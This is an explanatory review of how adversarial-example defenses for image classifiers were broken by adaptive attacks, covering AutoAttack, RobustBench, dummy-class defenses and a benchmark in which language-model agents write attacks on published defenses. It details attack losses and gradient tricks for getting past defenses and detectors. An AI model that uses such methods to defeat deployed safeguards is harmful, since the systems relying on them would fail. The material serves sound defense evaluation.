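Tramèr and colleagues warn against copying their attacks as templates, because for any given attack, someone can build a defense that blocks it without being robust. They also argue that no automated tool can replace the work of building an adaptive attack, though other researchers dispute this.

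### Consistent losses

A smooth loss can still lead an attacker to the wrong image. Suppose a classifier has one detector each for cat, dog and ship, and outputs the class with the highest score. A photograph of a cat scores (2, 1, 0). Staying within the budget, the attacker can reach image P, with scores (5, 4, 3), or image Q, with scores (1, 1.5, 0).

The attacker decides to maximize the highest score among the wrong classes:

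L = max over i ≠ y of hᵢ(x′),

where y is the true class and hᵢ is the score from detector i. Image P has L = 4 and image Q has L = 1.5, so the attacker picks P. But the classifier still labels P a cat, because the cat score rose as well, whereas it labels Q a dog. A better optimizer would not help, since P really is the maximum. Subtracting the score of the true class repairs the loss:

L′ = max over i ≠ y of hᵢ(x′) − h_y(x′).

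Now P has the value −1 and Q has 0.5, and L′ is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

The numbers here are invented, but L is a real loss. The inventors of asymmetrical adversarial training used it to attack one version of their defense, which trains a separate detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues expected this defense to hold because its design was simple and its inventors seemed to have done everything right. They replaced L with a multi-targeted loss that raises one chosen detector's score above all the others. Once that score is the highest, the attack keeps raising it, because the defense also rejects images on which every detector scores low. The new attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37% with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images.

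An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR, an ensemble of three networks with different numerical precision, takes a majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities and attacked the average. They knew this loss was inconsistent, since two networks can outvote a third however confident the third is, but they tried it first because it was simple. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better loss.

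### k-Winners-Take-All

The k-Winners-Take-All defense is designed to destroy the gradient. Its networks keep the k largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values (5, 4.01, 4) become (5, 4.01, 0). Raising the last value by 0.02 gives (5, 0, 4.02), so a tiny change switches one strong signal off and another on. The tested networks kept a tenth of the values in each layer. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the k-Winners-Take-All paper claimed a robust accuracy of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

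The defenders had run gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps without restarts. They had also tested the network on adversarial examples made with a separately trained copy, which they regarded as the strongest attack available without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in their internals. The best attacks of this type usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or lower.

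PGD with 400 steps did not work either. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot of the network's scores near a test image showed that they stayed almost level, jumped after a very small change to the image, and then stayed level until the next jump. PGD failed because the gradient describes only the slope of one short plateau and contains no information about the jumps.

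A staircase has the same property. If it rises 0.1 metres every 0.1 metres, its slope is zero almost everywhere, but between half a metre behind and half a metre ahead it rises 1 metre, which gives the true average slope of 1. Tramèr and colleagues applied this idea to the network by estimating an average slope at each step from 20,000 random changes. The changes had a standard deviation equal to the whole budget, so they spanned many plateaus. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack takes about two million evaluations per image, which is a lot of computation, but it needs only standard tools.

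### The Odds are Odd

This defense detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image. Its inventors assumed that noise changes the logits (class scores) of a clean image only slightly and those of an adversarial example a great deal. Let m(x) be the predicted class's lead over some other class, measured in logits. The detector computes

D(x) = m(x) − E [ m(x + δ) ],

the average amount of the lead that noise δ removes, and rejects the image if D is above a threshold for any other class. The inventors claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

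Splitting the statistic into these two parts showed why the standard attacks had failed. PGD tries to maximize the loss, so it produces images with an abnormally large lead m(x), which noise can reduce by a lot. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop just past the boundary between classes, where the lead is tiny and noise easily reverses the decision. Both types of image get a high D. The inventors had also combined PGD with EOT, which averages over the noise. This made the examples more stable under noise but left their leads as abnormally large as before.

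An attacker therefore needs an image whose lead and stability both look ordinary. Real images have both properties, so Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image x* from another class and used PGD to minimize

‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²,

where z stands for the logits. This always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the examples with one source of noise, and 10% in a slower version that combined ten sources and needed thousands of evaluations per image. Averaging the same objective over the noise brought detection to 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector rejects clean images. The inventors had used the right technique for randomness but applied it to an objective that the detector was built to notice.

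The attack may not defeat the detector when the underlying network is adversarially trained, because it is hard to make an image's logits match those of another class in such a network. Tramèr and colleagues leave this question open.

### Ensemble Diversity

Some defenses fail for more mundane reasons. Ensemble Diversity averages the predictions of several networks and trains them to differ in their predictions for the less likely classes, in the hope that one small change cannot fool them all. Its claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. The design doesn't hide the gradient, so ordinary PGD should work.

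The original evaluation included many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD and would tend to fail together. They ran for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget ε. A pixel value could therefore move at most ε, while a random starting point may lie almost 2ε from the best value. That may explain why a version of PGD that starts from the original image often did better than the version with a random start. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble also appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained network, by 30.4% to 27.8%, which Tramèr and colleagues thought unlikely.

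They changed the settings one by one:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts | 7% |
| Boundary attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the edge of the misclassified region towards the original image. It did not exist when the inventors published their defense, so they could not have used it to reach 0% accuracy. But plain PGD was enough to lower the accuracy from 48% to 7%, and anyone could have found that by increasing the number of steps until the accuracy stopped falling.

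### Mixup Inference

Mixup Inference blends the input with other images before classifying it. For an input x it forms

x̃ₖ = 0.6 x + 0.4 sₖ,

where each sₖ is a random image from a stored set, and it averages the logits for all the blends. The version under test used 15 blends, each with an image that the network assigned to a different class from x. Blending shrinks a change of 8/255 to 4.8/255, and the inventors also expected the large shift towards another image to break its effect.

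They applied the method to a network that had already undergone a form of adversarial training and had a robust accuracy of 42.5%. Blending raised robust accuracy to 63.4% against an attack that ignored it and to about 57% against their adaptive attack. Such a small difference is a warning sign, because an attack that takes a defense into account should normally do much better than one that doesn't.

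The paper described the adaptive attack in two incompatible ways, and the code showed which one the inventors had run. They had made several adversarial examples with plain PGD and averaged the finished images. None of those PGD runs accounted for the blending, and averaging the results did not correct for this. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack. At every step they drew new images sₖ, computed the gradient through all the blends, and moved x in the average direction. Fifty steps reduced accuracy to 43.9%, so an apparent gain of about 14 points over the base network shrank to 1.4. They expected more steps or restarts to lower accuracy further, but did not run them because each step was slow.

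### The other nine defenses

The remaining cases follow in brief. Figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 unless the table gives something else.

| Defense | Problem with the earlier test | Earlier result | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifiers: score each class by how well a model reconstructs the image and label | Attacked all four score terms, though one decided the outcome | Above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% |
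| Sparse Fourier transform: compresses the image first | No attack on compression and network together | Over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 changed pixels fools it; 15 without the defense |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy: picks the nearest of several target vectors | Used a loss unsuited to the network's extreme logits | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes: networks vote through binary codes | Numerically unstable gradient | 57% | Under 5% |
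| EMPIR: three networks of different precision vote | Did not adapt the loss to the vote | 13.5% at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency: compares transcripts of part of a recording and the whole | Details of the loss and its implementation | Attack often failed even with unlimited changes | Attack always succeeds; median change of 46, against 41 without the defense |
| ME-Net: drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | Did not average over the random choice | 35% | 15% |
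| Asymmetrical adversarial training: one detector per class | Wasted budget on irrelevant detectors | 30% and 55% for two versions | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength: rejects images that are unstable under noise or too far from a class boundary | Combined four loss terms with poor balance | Attacks succeeded 8.5% or 32% of the time in one test, depending on the loss | 0% |

The attack on the last defense in the table is the clearest example of a simple attack on a complicated target. To pass the defense's two tests, an adversarial image has to be stable under noise, which favours a point far from the boundary, but also close enough to the boundary to pass the second test. The defense's inventors had tried to express both requirements in one loss. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to find an adversarial image well past the boundary, then ran a binary search along the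 straight line between it and the original. If the midpoint was too far from the boundary, they moved towards the original, and if it was unstable, they moved away. This usually found a point that passed both tests, and when it didn't, they started again with a new adversarial image.

### Worse than adversarial training alone

Several of the thirteen teams combined their method with adversarial training and reported that the combination was more robust than either alone. Theme T6 comes from three cases in which the new attacks reversed that conclusion.

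| Combination | Reported | Under the new attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | Over 40% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | Over 40% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% | 37% | Somewhat above 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues give the figure of over 40% for ME-Net's network, a ResNet-18. The k-Winners-Take-All network had the same basic architecture and the same budget.

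If an added component blocks the attack used in adversarial training, the network trains on images that are only slightly harmful and learns little about the more harmful ones. ME-Net's adversarial training used BPDA, which handled the non-differentiable reconstruction, but did not average over the randomly dropped pixels. Its evaluation left out the same averaging, so the test was too easy to reveal the problem. Athalye and colleagues had seen the same problem with thermometer encoding in 2018.

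Asymmetrical adversarial training probably has a different flaw. The detectors for the wrong classes learn to give low scores to altered images, but the detector for the correct class trains only on clean ones, so nothing in training requires it to keep its score high under attack. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that training all the detectors on altered images might make the defense more robust.

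Showing that a user would do better to leave ME-Net out of adversarial training takes both a strong attack and a fair baseline. ME-Net appears to add up to ten points to adversarial training if the reported 50% is used, and even the 32% under the stronger attack would suggest a moderately robust defense if there were no baseline. The study's baselines are rough, and Tramèr and colleagues did not tune them for this purpose, but better tuning or early stopping would raise them and make the combinations look even worse.

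However, as one NeurIPS reviewer pointed out, most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested did not rely on adversarial training. The reviewer added that the many variants of adversarial training needed a similar test. Three reversals are enough to show that a combination can be weaker than its parts, but too few to show how often that happens.

### What the attacks left standing

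Tramèr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each original evaluation was adequate. A large drop in accuracy was enough to show that it was not, so they did not aim to reduce accuracy to zero, and some of their attacks did not.

The researchers were surprised by their results on ME-Net. When they removed the pixel-dropping and reconstruction and attacked the bare network, they still could not get its accuracy below 10%. The network had not been trained on adversarial examples, so training on damaged and reconstructed images seems to have made it slightly robust. This supports part of the reasoning behind ME-Net, even though the defense as a whole did far worse than its inventors had claimed. The researchers do not call any of the ideas behind the thirteen defenses worthless, and they leave it to future work to show a benefit under a strong adaptive attack.

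The final figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues think their figures for asymmetrical adversarial training are close to the true values because the defense is simple and has no obvious way to hide gradients, and because doubling the steps to 200 with ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. This makes a large remaining error unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

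Before publishing, they contacted all thirteen teams and offered their code or adversarial examples. Twelve confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. Their confirmations make it unlikely that the results depend on mistakes in the attack code or a misreading of the threat models.

One NeurIPS reviewer objected that nearly all the attacks used known techniques. This is true, and it supports the paper's main conclusion that the defenses' inventors could have found these failures with tools they already had. Another reviewer, who worked in computer security, wanted the paper to state more exactly what each attacker could see, since "white-box" covers access to gradients, training data and much else. According to the meta-review, the reviewers agreed after the rebuttal that the paper was valuable though imperfect, and NeurIPS accepted it.

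### A break in two and a half hours

Inventors of defenses and reviewers have limited time, so it matters how long an adaptive attack takes. Carlini, who co-wrote the thirteen-defense study, provided some direct evidence of this later in 2020 by recording his screen while he broke another defense.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed detecting attacks with honeypots. They train the network to assign a certain wrong class to any input containing a certain pattern, called the trapdoor. Gradient attacks tend to follow this easy route to a misclassification. The detector stores the trapdoor's signature, which is the average of the internal activations it produces, and rejects any input whose activations point in nearly the same direction.

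The original evaluation of the honeypot defense used the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, summarizes the claimed results as an AUC of at least 0.97 against all existing attacks and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack, which had more than six times the usual budget.

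Carlini began with a weighted sum of two goals:

maximize L_class − λ · L_detect,

where L_class is high when the network misclassifies the image, L_detect is high when its activations resemble the signature, and λ sets the balance. By trial and error he found that λ = 5 was too small, 10 too large, and 8 about right. This cut the AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula in their own adaptive attack without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

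A fixed weight wastes some of the budget. The attack may go on hiding an image from the detector long after the detector has stopped noticing it, while the classifier still gives the right answer. Carlini therefore worked on one goal at a time: if the network classified the image correctly, he increased L_class, and otherwise he reduced L_detect. Because these steps often undid each other, he also removed from each classification step the part that would have affected the detector. If g_c and g_d are the gradients of the two losses, the remaining direction is

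g_c − (g_c · g_d / ‖g_d‖²) g_d.

For example, with g_c = (3, 4) and g_d = (1, 0), a step along g_c makes the image more detectable. The formula leaves (0, 4), which still raises the classification loss but does not change the detection loss for a small step. This attack reduced the AUC to 0.02, so the detector almost always gave the adversarial image a less suspicious score than the clean one. Keeping the signature secret did not help the defense, because an attacker can estimate it by averaging the activations of ordinary adversarial examples.

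Carlini's (2020) *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* lasts 148 minutes and starts when he first opens the code. He spent most of the first hour preparing, which included reproducing the published result with a standard PGD attack to check his setup. He started on a stronger attack at 59 minutes and reached an AUC of 0.40 by 72 minutes. Splitting the loss into two modes lowered the AUC to 0.25 at 116 minutes, and further tuning and longer runs lowered it to 0.017 at 142 minutes. He describes such work as "often a purely mechanical process" and writes that the attacks on the thirteen defenses took a similar amount of time.

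A newcomer would need more time. Carlini had broken many defenses before and knew which loss to try, and the recorded time excludes any reading he did before opening the code. Still, designing and training a new defense takes far longer than an afternoon, so the time required is a poor excuse for leaving out a serious attack.

Shan and colleagues responded by adding two of Carlini's attacks to the final version of their paper. They accepted that both effectively broke the basic defense, and offered a partial remedy in which the detector compares only a small random subset of the activations and can change that subset at any time. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded almost 90% of the time against the basic version and about 40% when the detector used 5% of the activations. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and wrote that defense papers should include more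 rigorous attacks designed for the specific defense.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) developed Carlini's alternating attack into a general method and used it to defeat the honeypot defense, which by then included the random subsets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack succeeded every time with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, and 92% of the time even when the detector rejected half of them. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the examples got past their detector. The same method defeated three other published detectors, but Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying it blindly to new ones, which may have different weak points.

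## Standard attack suites and automated attackers

Tramèr and colleagues broke several of the thirteen defenses they studied with plain PGD after changing the step size, the number of steps or the loss. A program could make changes like these without any information about the defense. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is such a program. It runs four attacks with the same settings for every network and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

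### A step size that adjusts itself

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size during the run. Croce and Hein found that the loss of PGD with a fixed step size usually levels off after a few iterations, so a large number of steps is weak evidence that an attack was strong.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel value, and makes the steps smaller when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of iterations, N. APGD then checks its progress at fixed fractions of N:

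p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 ).

For N = 100, the checkpoints come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

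After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. The long first interval lets the attack explore the whole allowed region, and the shorter later intervals let it refine the best image it has found. It also uses momentum, combining three quarters of the new gradient step with one quarter of the previous move.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at three step sizes, on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with hidden gradients, where PGD did best with the extreme step size of 2ε. The average gain was small, with an average robust accuracy of 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the most successful version of PGD. Replacing cross-entropy with a new loss lowered APGD's figure to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than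 the step-size rule.

### The DLR loss

Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits. If z stands for the logits, p for the probabilities computed from them, and y for the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Suppose the logits are (5, 3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, so the four logit gradients have weights of −0.138, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, and PGD has a direction to follow.

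Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's decision on any image, because the order of the logits stays the same. But the probability of the second class is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, and the probability of the first class rounds to exactly 1. All four weights are then zero, so PGD doesn't move, and the network can look robust simply because its logits are large.

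Croce and Hein's replacement is the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR:

DLR(z, y) = − ( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 ),

where z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With logits of (500, 300, 100, 0) it is −200/400, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit makes no difference either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and is positive only when the network is wrong. If an attack raises the second logit in the example from 3 to 4.5, the loss rises to −0.125.

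AutoAttack runs one version of APGD with cross-entropy and the other with a targeted form of DLR, which aims for one wrong class t at a time:

− ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2 ).

The denominator has to change because the original one fails when the target class ranks third. In the example, the loss for the third class would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1, and it would stay at −1 as long as that class remained third, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. With the new denominator, the loss is −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and it rises as the target's logit gets closer to that of the correct class.

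### FAB and Square Attack

The other two attacks can succeed where both versions of APGD fail. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that makes the network err, rather than the highest loss within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. It follows the gradients of the logits, and it sometimes works on networks that mask the gradient of the loss. Square Attack, the random search over square patches that Javeri and colleagues used against Gradient Confusion, needs no gradients.

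Both targeted attacks try nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10. The three gradient attacks run for 100 iterations per run, and Square Attack is limited to 5,000 queries per image. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five networks in Croce and Hein's retest. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the first three networks and 0.031 (about 7.9/255) for the last two.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
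|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest network, PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy, the more accurate of two networks | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Controlling neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
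| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The attacks differed little on the contest network, whose gradients are reliable. On the softmax network, which produces extreme logits, the cross-entropy attack was almost useless, while targeted DLR succeeded on every image. The level-sets network has the same problem, with a cross-entropy gradient of zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD became much more effective when Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB failed completely, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, but Square Attack did well because it doesn't depend on the local gradient.

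Even attacks that are about equally strong can fool the network on different images. This is why the combined figure for the contest network is 0.24 points below the figure for the best single attack.

### Forty-nine networks retested

Croce and Hein's main test covered 49 networks without random components, from papers at leading conferences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. For that network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original paper had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks, and more than 30 for eight of those. The largest drop was on MNIST, from a reported 64.25% to 0.00%.

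The drops fall into two groups. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 in the main table, 16 changed by less than six points, and the other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points. The contest network is in the first group. One would expect a loss of three or four points if the network really is robust and the original attack was somewhat weak. The larger losses mean that most of the reported robustness did not exist.

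Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on networks with random components. They averaged the gradient over 20 samples at each step, as in EOT, and left out the FAB attack because its examples are so close to the class boundary that a small random change can undo them. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them. For one network, it was 9.92% instead of the reported 47.6%.

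These results are impressive for a test that nobody adjusted to any of the networks. They don't give a failure rate for the whole field, since some researchers did not reply to requests for their networks or could not supply them. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench

A standard test makes it possible to rank defenses from different papers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard built around AutoAttack. It ranks defenses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, with a fixed budget for each. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

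To enter a network on the leaderboard, developers need a public paper describing the method and must give the organizers the trained weights, which can stay private. The organizers then run the evaluation themselves. They may temporarily accept a network without its weights if the developers have run AutoAttack, but they mark the result as unverified and can remove it later. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on an existing entry, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure.

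The network must also meet three technical conditions:

- Its gradients are not zero in general. This excludes defenses that round the input, for example. BPDA can attack them, but someone has to choose a suitable replacement function for each defense.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input. Randomness makes the gradients noisy, averaging over it is not always enough, and robust accuracy itself needs a different definition if the answer can vary.
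- It does not run an optimization loop while classifying an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that defenses outside these limits, unless they come with a proof, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They admit that the limits could bias the leaderboard, but accept this to keep the ranking reliable. They say they would drop the limits if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses.

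A network can meet all three conditions and still get a misleading score. The k-Winners-Take-All network had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but giving Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one lowered this to 7.40%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had already lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the gradient attacks, a sign that the original score was unreliable. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever this gap exceeds 0.2 points. Even 7.40% was probably too high, since the attack by Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy to 0.16% on a different network from the same defense.

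The best CIFAR-10 network in the list distributed with the RobustBench software, as of 22 May 2026, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. The second-best has 73.10%, and TRADES ranks 64th of 76. In March 2021 the best figure was 66.56%. There may be better results than 73.71%, because the newest CIFAR-10 entries are from 2024 and the full leaderboard has a few more networks than this list.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. The best CIFAR-100 network in the list reaches 42.66%, and the best ImageNet network reaches 59.68% at half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR-10. Data and network size account for part of these gains, so judging them requires knowing how the leading networks were trained.

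### Defenses that optimize at test time

The third RobustBench condition excludes adaptive test-time defenses, which do extra work on each input before classifying it. They might run an optimizer to adjust the image or part of the network. "Adaptive" here describes the defense rather than the attack. A static defense stays fixed after training.

Adaptive test-time defenses are appealing because they can respond to each attack instead of relying on what they learned in training. But the loop they add at test time can hide the gradient from a standard attack suite. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine of these methods case by case. None significantly improved on static defenses, and some made the underlying static network less robust while requiring more computation for every image.

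Such a defense should be compared with the same network with the loop switched off. Croce, Gowal and colleagues still consider the approach promising, and the steps they recommend for evaluating it extend the 2019 checklist by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues.

### Dummy classes

Dummy-class defenses cause a different problem by changing what counts as a wrong answer. None of the three conditions excludes them, because they have ordinary gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop.

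*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) proposes adding a dummy copy of every class, so a network for K classes has 2K outputs and class y is paired with dummy class y + K. In training, clean images are assigned mainly to the original class and altered images mainly to its dummy. At inference, the defense converts a dummy answer back to the original class, so "dummy cat" counts as "cat". Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy partly because it forces the network to treat clean and altered images identically, and the dummy classes are meant to avoid this.

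The trouble for AutoAttack is that it tries to push the correct class below any other class. For an ordinary classifier, the attack has succeeded when

z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ < 0.

With dummy classes, the easiest way to satisfy this is often to raise the dummy partner, because the network learned in training to send altered images there. The defense converts the answer back, and the image is still classified correctly. The real condition for success is

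max( z_y, z_y+K ) − max over i not in {y, y+K} of zᵢ < 0.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and the input is a photograph of a cat. An attacker can reach image A, with logits (3, 2, 1) for the real classes and (5, 0, 0) for the dummies, or image B, with (2, 3, 1) and (2.5, 0, 0). The first formula gives −2 for A and −1 for B, so the attacker chooses A. But the defense still classifies A as a cat, because its highest logit belongs to the dummy cat. The second formula gives 3 for A and −0.5 for B, so the attacker correctly chooses B, the adversarial example. The first formula, the ordinary objective, is what Tramèr and colleagues call an inconsistent loss, because a better score on it does not necessarily mean a better attack.

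Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack based on the second condition. It lowers the logits of both the correct class and its dummy, adjusting the weight on each as it runs, because lowering only the larger one would let the other have the highest logit. It also divides the logits by the gap between the two highest so that, as with DLR, their scale cannot make the gradient vanish.

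On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a leading dummy-class defense had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack but 29.52% under DAWA. For a version combined with PGD adversarial training, Yu and colleagues report 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under DAWA with 100 iterations, and 26.42% under a longer run that also targeted specific classes.

So AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of this defense by roughly a factor of two. The corrected figures are well below the contest network's 44.04%. That network has no dummy classes, but it may also differ in size and training.

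The correction came from reading the defense's decision rule and writing down what an attack would have to do to succeed. It needed no new method of searching for adversarial examples. AutoAttack's definition of success was fixed in advance, so it doesn't adapt to a defense's decision rule.

### Whether a fixed test is enough

Dummy classes support Tramèr and colleagues' view that no automated tool can replace an adaptive attack. An automated test is more likely to overstate robustness once it becomes standard, because researchers keep the ideas that score well on it.

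Croce and Hein observe that researchers who tried to follow the guidelines for adaptive evaluation, available since 2019, still overstated the robustness of their defenses, and blame the lack of a protocol that works without tuning for every new defense.

Having outside researchers test a defense, instead of its inventors, has not worked well either. An earlier site, robust-ml.org, collected robustness claims and invited other researchers to test them, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that these tests were too infrequent to give an up-to-date picture. An automated attack avoids this delay because it can test every entry the day it arrives.

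The organizers of RobustBench softened their position. In late 2020, they wrote in the Q&A on their website that one could estimate robustness accurately "without adaptive attacks" if the benchmark restricted which defenses it accepted. They later changed this to "mostly without adaptive attacks" and described the two approaches as complementary. In the RobustBench paper's acknowledgements, they thank the NeurIPS reviewers for making the discussion of this question more balanced.

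The evidence favours each side for a different kind of defense. For conventional adversarial training, AutoAttack is close to the strongest attack available. Combining it with another strong attack lowered the robust accuracy of the three leading CIFAR-10 networks of 2021 by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. For defenses with an unusual mechanism, AutoAttack can overstate robust accuracy by close to 30 points, as it does with dummy classes. A low score is reliable in both cases, but a high score is much better evidence for a new adversarial training method than for a defense that changes how the network produces its answer.

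*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that automatically assembles an attack suite from AutoAttack's component attacks. The program can find stronger or faster combinations, but a combination would still fail against dummy classes if every attack in it assumed the wrong decision rule.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a secondary account by a single independent researcher, describes three more studies that bear on the reliability of fixed suites. One found an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses. Another found that the robustness of diffusion purifiers collapses once the attacker overcomes the two obstacles to testing them, by computing the gradients correctly and sampling enough of the randomness. In the third, networks did worse than random guessing when researchers took the worst result over many kinds and strengths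 of attack. That result is a warning about deployment, but it doesn't show that AutoAttack is unreliable, because many of those attacks fall outside the budget within which the networks were claimed to be robust.

### Language-model agents as attackers

An automated attacker that could read a defense and choose its own method would avoid much of this dispute. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how close language models were to doing that by giving them published defenses and asking them to write working attacks. Carlini took two and a half hours to do this job in his recording.

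The *AutoAdvExBench* preprint drew its defenses from 612,495 research papers from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 about adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that seemed to propose defenses. The researchers then dropped papers without public code and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 211 clearly different defenses. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the code for only 46 of these papers. The others failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. Some papers had several defenses or several versions of the code, so the final set has 51 implementations.

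The second set consists of 24 exercises from a self-study course that Google published in 2020. These are also real defenses from the literature, but the course's developers rewrote them to be as short and clear as possible. Comparing the two sets shows how much of the difficulty comes from the messy code that researchers release.

For each defense, the agent gets the source code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images. It can also get the paper, but early trials suggested that this did not help. It has to return altered images within the budget, and it can run any code and make unlimited attempts. An attack succeeds if it lowers accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

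| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

These figures from the published conference paper replace the lower ones in the preprint. The two Claude models are almost equal on the exercises, but the newer one breaks more than twice as many real implementations. Testing only on clean exercises would have missed most of the improvement.

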